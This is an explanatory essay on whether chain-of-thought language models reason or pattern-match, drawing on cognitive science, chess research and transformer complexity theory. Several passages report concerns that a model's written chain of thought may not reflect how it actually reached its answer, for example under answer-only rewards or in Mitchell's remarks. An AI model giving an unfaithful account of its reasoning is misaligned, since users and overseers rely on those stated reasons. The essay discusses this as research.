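# Can repeated fuzzy pattern matching become reasoning, and is it the best route to it?

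## What does it mean to say that repeated pattern matching becomes reasoning?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Developers train one on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which now do things that people do by reasoning. Such models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

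Each prediction looks like pattern matching, because the network has absorbed regularities from its training text and continues a new text in a similar way. The question is whether enough of these steps, each feeding the next, can add up to reasoning. People often confuse this with the question of whether repeated pattern matching is the best way to build a machine that reasons. Even if it can produce reasoning, it may not be the best way, since a method can work and still waste data or electricity.

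### One token at a time

The unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word. To produce one, the network makes a single forward pass. Software turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers, the network's layers transform those lists one after another, and out comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text. Then the pass runs again on the longer text. With x₁ … xₜ for the tokens so far and f for the forward pass, the whole procedure is

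xₜ₊₁ ~ f(x₁, …, xₜ)

with t going up by one each time. (The "~" means that the software draws the next token from the probabilities f gives.) The function f stays the same throughout. The network's weights do not change while it is answering, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers. Only the text grows. Software does keep some of the earlier passes' work to save time, but that store holds nothing that the text does not already determine. So a result that the model wrote at step 40 is there as input at step 41, and that is all "iteration" means in this context.

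Take 478 + 325. A model that answers at once has to begin with the first digit of the answer, which is the hardest one. It is 8 and not 7 only because the 8 and the 5 in the units column make a carry, which then pushes the tens column up to ten. A model that writes out its working can start at the other end:

- 8 + 5 = 13, write 3, carry 1
- 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1
- 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, write 8
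- answer: 803

Every line is a fact from a child's exercise book. A column holds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 such facts to know. Pairs of three-digit numbers already come to 810,000, and pairs of twenty-digit numbers to about 10⁴⁰, far more than any collection of text could contain. Two hundred familiar facts plus a written carry therefore cover sums that nobody has ever written down. This is the main intuition in favour of the idea that repeated matching can become reasoning. (Real models often lump several digits into one token, which complicates the picture without changing it much.)

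Column addition takes more than recalling single-digit sums. It also requires choosing the next column, copying the right digits and stopping at the end. A calculator has a circuit designed to control these steps, but a language model must produce "now the tens" by the same next-token prediction that produces "8 + 5 = 13". If the model orders the steps by matching them to worked sums in its training data, it is unclear whether to call the result an algorithm or a very good imitation of one. Much of the controversy is about cases like this.

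François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles discussed below, draws a more pessimistic lesson from addition in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He writes that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of digit pairs will be very accurate but never perfect, because it guesses by interpolating between sums it has seen. As he describes it, the network goes straight from the question to the answer, so his example is good evidence about a single step of pattern matching but rather weak evidence about many steps run in a loop.

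### From prompting trick to training method

In 2022 researchers found that a model answers simple logic and maths problems better if the prompt contains worked examples, or just asks it to think step by step. The text the model writes before its answer is called a "chain of thought". Like the written carry, but in ordinary language, it is an intermediate step that the model reads back as input for everything that follows.

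Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought without prompting. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024, and other companies soon followed. Such a model is still a language model running the same loop, for many more turns. Outsiders have trouble studying the strongest ones because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains. Much of the critical research uses smaller open models, and every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that its negative findings may not apply to the latest products.

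A large part of the training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the tokens of the accepted attempts more probable. The method suits coding and mathematics, where the verifier can be a test suite, a proof checker, or the known answer to a sum. If the verifier looks only at the final answer, an attempt that reaches 803 through two mistakes that cancel earns the same reward as one with no mistakes. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and at Anthropic, told the magazine he doubts that this kind of training encourages models to write chains of thought that reflect how they got their answers.

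### Exact and fuzzy matching

"Pattern matching" covers two different operations. Exact matching checks for identity. A lookup table either contains the key or does not, and a rule such as "if A then B; A; therefore B" applies to anything with exactly that form. Fuzzy matching produces an output based on how similar the input is to past examples. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet gives the example of a person who keeps finding beetles in the backyard. After enough of them, the person has a few prototypes in mind and guesses whether a new beetle will bite by comparing it with the closest one. A programmer who notices that two functions have exactly the same structure, and merges them into one, is using exact matching. Chollet associates fuzzy matching with perception and intuition, and exact matching with reasoning and planning.

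Fuzzy matching can do more than find near-duplicates. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, tested this with "Jabberwocky" language, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They took ordinary passages and replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words with invented strings, but kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed". Then they asked language models to translate the passages. Given a whole story in this form, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair".

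That story was unpublished. For another test they used an American football report on the day it appeared, so that it could not have been in the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered "88 receptions for 884 yards" exactly from only the grammar and the numbers 88 and 884. In a third test, OpenAI's o3 reconstructed a post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw as a question about MSG. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas changed one nonsense place name to "the Netherlands", that single clue changed o3's reading of the whole text to a question about Dutch smoked beef, and it got nearly everything else right.

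No database lookup can do this, so the experiments are good evidence that pattern matching is more than copying. They are weaker evidence that it can become reasoning. In the football report, the player's "seven years of relative mediocrity" came back as "earlier seasons of steady growth", which is close to the opposite. The garbled text did not contain the missing information, but the error shows that fuzzy matching fills gaps with something typical. A reader who wants the gist will not mind, but in a sum or a proof, a typical line that happens to be false spoils everything after it. Also, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are reasoning models that may have worked through the clues at length before answering, so the experiments do not isolate what a single match can do.

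### Two senses of "reasoning"

In the process sense, reasoning means taking steps that each follow from earlier ones, by rules that hold whatever the steps are about. A calculator is the pure case because its procedure works the same way whatever the values. As Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas point out, a calculator that can add 3 + 5 can therefore also add 5 + 3. In the performance sense, reasoning means solving new problems that need many dependent steps, regardless of what happens inside the system.

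A system can follow valid steps without being good at solving problems, and vice versa. A calculator follows valid steps, but it can solve a problem only after somebody has reduced it to arithmetic. In the other direction, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute mentions AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It relies on statistical associations too complicated for anyone to identify, but biologists still use it.

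People who mean different things by "reasoning" can argue for a long time without disagreeing about any fact. In the June 2024 podcast episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the host Dwarkesh Patel put a school problem to Chollet. A class has 30 students; one-fifth are twelve years old, one-third are thirteen and one-tenth are eleven. How many are some other age? (The answer is eleven, because six, ten and three add up to nineteen.) Models at the time got about 95% of such problems right. Patel thought this obviously took reasoning, since the model has to handle the fractions and combine several results. Chollet called the test a memorisation benchmark.

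Chollet then offered two definitions of reasoning. In the first, a system has a stock of program templates in memory, finds the one that fits the puzzle, puts in the new numbers and runs it. He was willing to call that reasoning. In the second, the system has no template for the puzzle and must build a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones, which he considers far harder and far more valuable. Patel objected that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has "memorised" algebra. Chollet more or less agreed about the child, saying that somebody who learns to add is memorising a program too, and that school is mostly memorisation.

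By this point, Patel and Chollet agreed that the model could solve the class-of-thirty problem and that people learn such things by drill. They still disagreed about what larger models would learn, which has little to do with what the word "reasoning" means. Patel expected them to pick up more and more general patterns, until it no longer mattered whether they were fetching a program or composing one. Chollet expected them to pick up more templates but remain helpless on problems that fit none of them. His stricter definition of reasoning also combines the two senses of the word, because it requires both performance on new problems and a particular way of achieving it.

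There is a similar confusion in the dispute over a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers reported that reasoning models suffer "complete accuracy collapse" on certain puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave Quanta Magazine two replies. He said that the failure came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. This answers the criticism directly, and repeating the experiment could test it. He also said that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do, which changes the subject from process to performance. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose own laboratory published results like Apple's, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning.

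### What "best" could mean

"Optimal" means nothing until somebody says what counts. Five criteria cover most of what people in this debate care about:

- data needed: how many examples the method requires before it works
- computation needed, both in training and again for each problem
- reliability on the kinds of problem that the method can handle
- reach beyond familiar cases
- ease of checking, meaning how cheaply someone else can tell a right answer, or a right step, from a wrong one

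How well a method works depends on the task. Chollet writes in *Deep Learning with Python* that teaching a neural network to sort a list of five numbers takes a massive amount of training data, and that the network will still make occasional mistakes. It has to be retrained to sort lists of ten numbers, whereas a few lines of ordinary code sort lists of any length correctly every time. But for recognising handwritten digits, a program of thousands of lines might get 90% right, while a network trained on plenty of examples does better with much less work.

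The same trade-off appears in how the two kinds of system learn. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, adjusts the network's parameters in whatever direction reduces the error. Chollet told Patel that this uses computation efficiently but needs a lot of data. A search through possible programs can work from one or two examples, but it has too many candidates to try.

A system can also solve more unfamiliar problems by using more computation. Chollet designed ARC, a set of small puzzles on coloured grids, so that each has a rule the solver has not met before. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on them at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet considers efficiency part of intelligence, so for him the high cost counts against the result. Someone who only wants the puzzles solved will see a success at a price that may fall.

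### Where the main parties stand

Bubeck answers yes most directly. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta Magazine about the unit distance proof, adding that people do not use a proof checker when they reason. He has a strong case in the performance sense, since the model solved a problem that mathematicians had left open. But his claim is about process, and his evidence for that is thinner. He said that anyone can look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI had released a rewritten summary of it, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. A tidy summary of a successful search will look like human reasoning even if the search itself did not.

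Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, agrees with Bubeck that a reasoning model is an ordinary language model with more training, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He calls what the models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, and closer to pattern matching. In his account, the model has taken in a vast number of written solutions, and it recalls and combines similar text until it has a plausible answer, which a verifier can then accept or reject. On this view, the words in the chain of thought help the model retrieve the right material, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, and need not describe any reasoning. This would explain some odd experimental results, such as models that did as well after researchers replaced the correct intermediate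 steps with irrelevant ones.

Kambhampati presents this as a working hypothesis, and he does not deny the achievements ("We are in wondrous times"). The hypothesis is weakest on how the pieces are joined. If a system can join familiar pieces into a proof that nobody had before, the joining is the part that most needs explaining, and calling it "retrieval" does not explain it. Kambhampati could be right about the process and Bubeck about the performance, and some of the dispute between their camps probably comes from treating these as rival answers to one question.

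Mitchell's position is the easiest to defend, partly because she claims less. She says that chains of thought improve results, but that their text need not be faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be cut without loss. So a model may be right for the wrong reasons. This may not matter much where a machine can verify the answer, but it matters a great deal in other fields, where users have to rely mostly on the reasons. She also thinks the field lacks good ways to find out when this happens. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" and suggests adapting the methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals.

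Chollet, though known as a sceptic, told Patel that pattern matching and true reasoning lie on a spectrum, that people always do some mixture of both, and that even someone proving a theorem relies on the remembered shape of other proofs. He objects that a trained network is a smooth curve fitted to data, and is of little use beyond cases close to that data. In *Deep Learning with Python* he allows that one could, "to an extent", embed discrete programs in such a curve, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients will pass through any set of points, but he thinks this is a poor way to get them. He prefers to let networks guide a search for explicit programs, an approach Knoop and Chollet (2024) describe in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*.

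The o3 result changed his view on the point that matters most for iteration, whether language models can do more than fetch programs. In June 2024 he had said they could not. That December, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he wrote that o3 gets past this limit by "generating and executing its own programs", with the chain of thought itself as the program. He said he was guessing at how o3 works. If the guess is right, a network that he thought could only retrieve began to do what he considered real reasoning once it could write at length and search among its own drafts. He was still not optimistic about the models in general. In March 2026 he told Fast Company that they were still "reliant on memorization and retrieval", and that this was why they got lost in ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made of small video games without instructions.

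Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reject the contrast between pattern matching and real thinking that most of the others start from. They hold that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence in both people and machines, and that the complaint "merely pattern matching" wrongly assumes that real thinking means executing a logical algorithm. Agüera y Arcas's online book comes close to stating the iteration thesis outright. According to its chapter *Generality* (Antikythera), a network that answers at once is open to biases and trick questions, while the same network can give a much better reasoned answer if it has time to write down intermediate results and plans, though this takes more effort.

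Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas still have to explain mathematics, where people do manage long chains of exact steps. They suggest that people do this with "cognitive prostheses", tools such as numerals, diagrams and language, which let a pattern-matching mind handle larger and more abstract patterns than it could unaided. One example is the carry written above a column of digits. If they are right, a language model using chain of thought is doing something people have done since they first kept accounts. The claim that repeated pattern matching becomes reasoning then depends as much on facts about people as on facts about machines.

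## Do people reason by repeated pattern matching?

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas suggest that people do exact reasoning by using pattern matching on numerals and diagrams. If so, repeated matching has already become reasoning at least once. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, is the earliest full statement of this idea. "PDP" stands for parallel distributed processing, the group's name for what most people now call neural networks. Its members were connectionists, who held that thinking comes from many simple units passing signals along weighted connections, without stored rules.

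### Seeing the next step

The networks in the chapter work by settling. The simplest has 16 units and interprets a Necker cube, a line drawing that a viewer can see as facing left or right. Each unit stands for a guess about one corner, such as "this is the lower left corner of the front face". Guesses that fit together have positive connections, and rival guesses have negative ones. The network updates one unit at a time, and the updates push up the total

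G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ inputᵢaᵢ

where aᵢ is the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and inputᵢ is the evidence that the drawing gives to unit i. G measures how well the guesses fit each other and the drawing. The units have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible on-off states, but the network nearly always ends in one of two: the left-facing cube or the right-facing one.

A single pattern match is a fair model of recognising something at a glance, but a poor model of arithmetic. Rumelhart and colleagues ask how people can do logic if their basic operations are not logical, and answer that people turn a hard problem into a series of easy acts of perception. Hardly anyone can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. But a child can learn to write one number under the other, and then to see that a 6 goes at the bottom of the right-hand column, because 2 × 3 is 6. Writing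 the 6 changes the page, so the child looks again, sees what to write next, and carries on until they reach the answer, 281,946. A language model's chain of thought follows the same loop, with its growing text in place of the paper.

On this account, people need three abilities to reason: matching patterns, predicting what an action will do, and changing their surroundings. Other animals also match patterns, but unlike them, people can change their surroundings so that marks on a page stand for something else.

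People also do sums in their heads, but Rumelhart and colleagues argue that they do this mostly by imagining the sums on paper. With the syllogism "all A are B; no C are B; therefore no C are A", for example, a person can draw a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, draw a circle for C outside both, and see the conclusion. Someone who has done this often enough can imagine the circles instead.

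They built a small demonstration with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A network of 67 units takes in a board and settles on a move, using 40 units that look for patterns along the eight lines, such as two enemy pieces in a row. A nearly identical network settles on the opponent's reply. When the output of each becomes the input of the other, the pair plays a whole game without an outside board. (In the game they print, one side makes an early mistake and loses.)

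The demonstration is modest, since the researchers designed the pattern detectors themselves and the game is tiny. They call their ideas about thinking "highly speculative". A more serious gap concerns where notation comes from. People usually learn notation that their culture developed over a long period, and the researchers acknowledge that inventing a new one may take a kind of abstract thinking that their account leaves out. The pencil-and-paper argument therefore explains how a person can carry out long multiplication much better than it explains how anyone invented it.

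### John loves Mary

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more basic objection to connectionism. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because the book lists each sentence separately, but real speakers are never like that. The natural explanation is that a speaker builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule. Thought is systematic too, since anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts must also have parts that the mind can rearrange.

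Association does not guarantee this. A network learns whatever connections its examples favour, and it could learn to infer "John left" from "John left and Mary stayed" without learning to do the same for any other pair of statements. A network might still turn out to be systematic, but that would not establish connectionism as a rival theory. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing a "language of thought", meaning inner symbols with a grammar, it is not an alternative to the theory that the mind runs on such symbols.

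Connectionists tried several replies. Rumelhart and colleagues had already suggested giving a network separate sets of units for the different roles an object can play, so that "John as lover" and "John as loved" would be different patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in such schemes connects the two patterns, so a network could have one without the other. Jordan Pollack, Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and others built networks that they or their supporters offered as answers to the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists these networks and concludes that it was generally unclear whether they met it.

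The boldest reply was that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but which almost no one can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory. They argued that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they already know the rules and only need the extra memory. Rumelhart and colleagues thought that tools like pencil and paper are a large part of what lets people follow rules in the first place. These views are hard to test against each other, since nearly everyone who can do long multiplication learned it on paper.

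The objection has lasted because its simple cases are hard to deny. They show that similarity to past examples is not enough, and that a reasoner must be able to let John and Mary swap places. But this ability may not need to be built in. A network might learn it from enough examples, and experiments can test whether a given network has.

### One system or two

People may reason both by matching patterns and by following rules. In *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, Sloman (1996) gives the example of working out change at a till. Sometimes the answer springs to mind, and sometimes a person has to break up the amounts and do the arithmetic. He argues that the first kind of answer comes from an associative system, which works by similarity and by what has occurred together in time, and the second from a rule-based system, which works on symbols with logical content and variables.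 Both systems can work on the same problem at once and reach different answers. Sloman's main evidence is a set of experiments in which people seem to believe two contradictory answers at the same time.

Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, reply that Sloman's distinction is too loose and that he should tie it to explicit models of each kind of process. They also suggest that the contradictory beliefs may come from ambiguous wording, since someone who gives two answers may have understood the question in two ways.

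Another problem with using Sloman's theory against the 1986 one is that his own example may fit both. In it, the person at the till handles the amounts "as taught to do in school". Rumelhart and colleagues would agree, and add that school taught a series of matches which the person now runs in imagination. A worked answer could then differ from a quick one by using many matches instead of one, so the two ways of thinking would not need two mechanisms.

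The theories do differ on one point, because a rule should work equally well on everything it covers, and people's rules often do not. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) describes an earlier experiment of Lupyan's on even numbers. People who could state the rule correctly were slower to judge that 798 is even, and often called it odd. Many of those who got it right still said that 798 is "less even" than 400. Similarity to a typical even number seems to have influenced what should be an exact test. But these people did know the rule, so a defender of two systems can say that the associative system was interfering with the rule-based one.

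### What chess masters see

Chess is useful here because a strong player has to both recognise positions and work through sequences of moves. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or fewer, but better ones.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon studied what chess masters see when they look at a board. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board. After five seconds they hid the board and asked the player to rebuild it from memory. On the first attempt the master put about 16 pieces in the right place, the club player eight and the beginner four. When they placed the pieces at random instead, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

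So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon explain the result by "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player stores as one item. If short-term memory holds about five items, each a group of four or five pieces, a master can remember more than twenty pieces. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions within a second but rebuilt these hardly any better than the others (83% of pieces against 79%), so the master was not simply recalling whole games. Familiarity with smaller patterns helped, and those patterns can appear in a game that nobody has played before.

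The original experiment tested only one master, and later research corrected several details. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, accept that strong players have a small advantage on random positions and search slightly deeper than weaker players. They also report much larger chunks than the original experiment found, up to 17 pieces on average for masters and grandmasters. The earlier estimate was too low partly because a player's hand can hold only so many pieces.

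Their account of search matters most for the iteration thesis. A pattern on the board suggests a move. The player imagines making it and looks at the resulting position, where new patterns suggest further moves. On this account, looking ahead is a series of recognitions, and the imagined board holds the intermediate results, as paper does in long multiplication.

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this theory overstated the role of recognition. In an experiment, he and a colleague found that stronger players were no better at remembering random positions but were better at finding good moves in them. Gobet and Simon reply that familiar patterns can appear a few moves into the search, even if the starting position has none. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody can easily observe what a player recognises on an imagined board.

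The loop also needs an exact part, because a player who was only roughly right about which squares a knight can reach would soon be analysing positions that the rules don't allow. Recognition can also mislead players. Gobet and Simon cite Pertti Saariluoma's finding that players tend to choose a familiar route to checkmate even when there is a shorter, less common one.

### The same mistakes

Studdiford and Lupyan offer the most direct recent evidence that people and language models reason in the same way. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers. In one, a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Is the painting now north or south of Ali? It is still north, because turning around doesn't change where Ali or the painting is. In another, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The expected answer is that the soup gets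 colder.

The study tested 142 people and 46 language models on the problems, and a second group of 70 people to see whether the mistakes were just carelessness. (The methods section gives lower numbers, of 25 models and 49 people in the second group.) The main group of people got 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with a distant landmark such as a city (64%) than with a nearby object such as a painting (58%), although compass directions work the same way for both. In a follow-up set of problems, 79% saw that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so about stew.

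These errors were systematic. People in the second group tended to repeat them when they saw the same problem again, and would defend their wrong answers in writing. The models had similar trouble. Google's Gemma-4-12b matched people best, with its preference for the right answer correlating at 0.89 with human accuracy across the 22 combinations of topic and question form. The match on individual problems was weaker, but simple word statistics did not account for it.

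Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, though they sometimes call them "neurons". For each problem they wrote three variants with a change that should alter the answer, such as "north" to "south", and three with a change that should not, such as "painting" to "mountain". They ran the model on a variant, copied one head's activity into a run on the original problem, and measured

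effect = D(original) − D(original with the copied activity)

where D is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A head is "content-sensitive" if swapping paintings for mountains has more effect through it than swapping north for south, and "abstraction-sensitive" if the reverse is true.

The models had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. When the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive heads in Gemma-4-12b, its behavior quickly became less like people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The results were similar across the 15 models they tested this way. They conclude that the models behave like people because they match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

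The claim about models is fairly well supported, but the control has a weakness. The random heads were not from the same layers as the content-sensitive heads, which tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that comes later. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also made the model less accurate, so some of the lost resemblance to people may come from general damage to the model. Other studies of model internals use different methods and may not share this problem.

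The inference from models to people is much weaker, partly because nobody switched off anything in a human brain. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they would probably pick up human mistakes whatever mechanism they used. We would therefore expect similar errors whether both people and models match patterns or only models do.

Some of the "errors" may not be errors. In one problem, a bowling ball is close to Ali, who throws it. According to the answer key, the ball is still close to Ali, but only about one person in ten agreed. In the soup problem, a reader may reasonably assume that the story mentions the stove because it matters to the soup. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity and say they asked only which answer was more likely. But a person who fills in an unstated detail may be reasoning well about a slightly different story.

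The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87% right, well above the human average. They resembled people less because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the internals of these models. They think the simplest explanation is that the models are still matching patterns, using abstractions better suited to the task, but their experiment does not show this. Gemma-4-12b answered directly, so the evidence about its attention heads applies only to answers given without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and it wrote longer chains of thought on the problems that people found harder. The extra steps may have corrected a bad first match. Testing this would require giving the same model the same problems with and without a chain of thought.

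Studdiford and Lupyan also argue that pattern matching is the better method for everyday life, because most practical problems are open-ended and the details that an abstract rule discards are often informative. For example, stew usually is on a stove. They do not extend this argument to syllogisms, deduction or arithmetic, where they say that people often fail without outside help. They say people succeed at these by using diagrams and procedures they have learned to carry out on paper, which is much the same explanation that Rumelhart and colleagues give. None of the 433 problems tests that explanation.

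## Can repeating a limited step produce conclusions that no single step can reach?

Rumelhart and colleagues held that people do long multiplication through a series of easy glances at the page. If that is right, many glances must be able to reach an answer that one glance can't. This is hard to prove about people, but computer scientists have proved a good deal about transformers because they can write down a transformer's design exactly. Some of their theorems are about computing power, meaning whether any setting of the network's weights solves the problem. Others are about learning, meaning whether training would find those weights and how many examples it would take.

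### What one pass can compute

In each layer of a transformer, all positions in the text gather information from earlier positions at the same time. A longer input adds positions to each layer but doesn't add layers, so information goes through the same number of successive changes whether the input has ten words or ten thousand.

Computer scientists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

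A TC⁰ circuit works roughly like a crowd of clerks who all work at once. Each clerk can read any number of notes from the previous round, but they must finish in a fixed number of rounds, say twenty, however long the input is. Such circuits can still add and multiply long numbers. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

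### Five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone reads out a list of swaps. Where does each cup end up? Take four swaps:

- start: A B C D E
- swap positions 1 and 3: C B A D E
- swap positions 2 and 3: C A B D E
- swap positions 3 and 5: C A E D B
- swap positions 1 and 2: A C E D B

Each line can be worked out from the line above it and one swap. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements and there are ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 facts is enough to track the cups through a list of any length, much as 200 facts were enough for column addition.

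Getting the last line without writing the others is much harder. Counting how often each swap occurs doesn't help, because the order matters. If the first two swaps changed places, the row after them would be B C A D E. One good shortcut is for the clerks to merge neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then keep merging the results in pairs until one remains. That takes six rounds for 64 swaps and ten for 1,024. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

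Nobody has found a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds. In 1986 David Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class named NC¹, which lets circuits get slowly deeper as the input grows. A fixed-depth method for the cups would therefore solve all of those problems too, and TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most specialists think they differ, but this is a conjecture. (With four cups, a fixed-depth method does exist.)

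Small transformers behave as the conjecture predicts. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained some from scratch to combine rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote out the partial results could do the task, while those that answered at once mostly got about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

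Li and colleagues tested whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from during training. They trained other models to predict the same partial results, but never let them read those results back as input. These models still failed, so the benefit came from feeding the steps back in.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that if you delete a trained model's chain of thought, its accuracy can't exceed the task's "ceiling", the best score that any fixed-depth circuit can reach. Replacing the chain with filler words or a restatement of the question doesn't help, because neither carries intermediate results.

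For a close relative of the cup problem, a single step can do no better than guessing, again assuming the conjecture. In experiments, small transformers with a chain solved lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements perfectly, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained without a chain did well on short lists but failed on longer ones. With more layers, they could handle longer lists before failing, as expected from the clerks' shortcut.

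He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that steps in sequence are needed, because nobody knows the ceiling for such problems, and a model that has practised answering at the end of a long chain may simply be bad at answering without one.

### What more steps add

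How much power a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give the most systematic account. For an input of n tokens, their results and earlier ones come to this:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems that a computer can solve with very little memory (the class L) |
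| about n | every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| a power of n, such as n² or n³ | exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once, symbol by symbol, and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. In the cups example, each of the 120 arrangements is a state.

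A chain of length log n adds little because there are few possible chains that short. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about ten. Ten binary tokens have only 1,024 possible combinations, and a fixed-depth circuit can try them all at once and keep the one that is consistent. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that, in their version of the transformer, logarithmically many steps don't make it possible to solve any problem outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise found no concrete reasoning problem on which so short a chain would help.

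Their general result has the form

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

where CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer solves with t written steps. TIME(t) is what a Turing machine solves in about t steps, SPACE(t + log n) is what one solves with about that much memory, and "⊆" means "is contained in".

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a long tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell of the tape at a time, and a finite table of rules. A rule might be "in state 5, if the symbol is 1, write a 0, move left, and go to state 2". The machine only finds the rule that exactly fits its current state and symbol, applies it, and repeats. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have known that this is enough to compute anything that any computer can.

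To prove the left half of the formula, Merrill and Sabharwal make a transformer imitate such a machine, one token per step, with the growing text serving as the tape. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The transformer adds up the moves to locate the head. It then looks back to the last token written at that cell to find the symbol there, and applies one rule to produce the next token.

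Repeated exact matching can compute anything computable, so repetition isn't the doubtful part of the iteration thesis. The newer theorems show that a transformer's forward pass can supply the exact match, but they don't show that fuzzy matching becomes exact when repeated. In the construction, a lookup succeeds only if two numbers are equal, and the attention heads put all their weight on the best-matching positions. Merrill and Sabharwal chose the network's weights by hand, and a trained network might approximate them well, badly or not at all.

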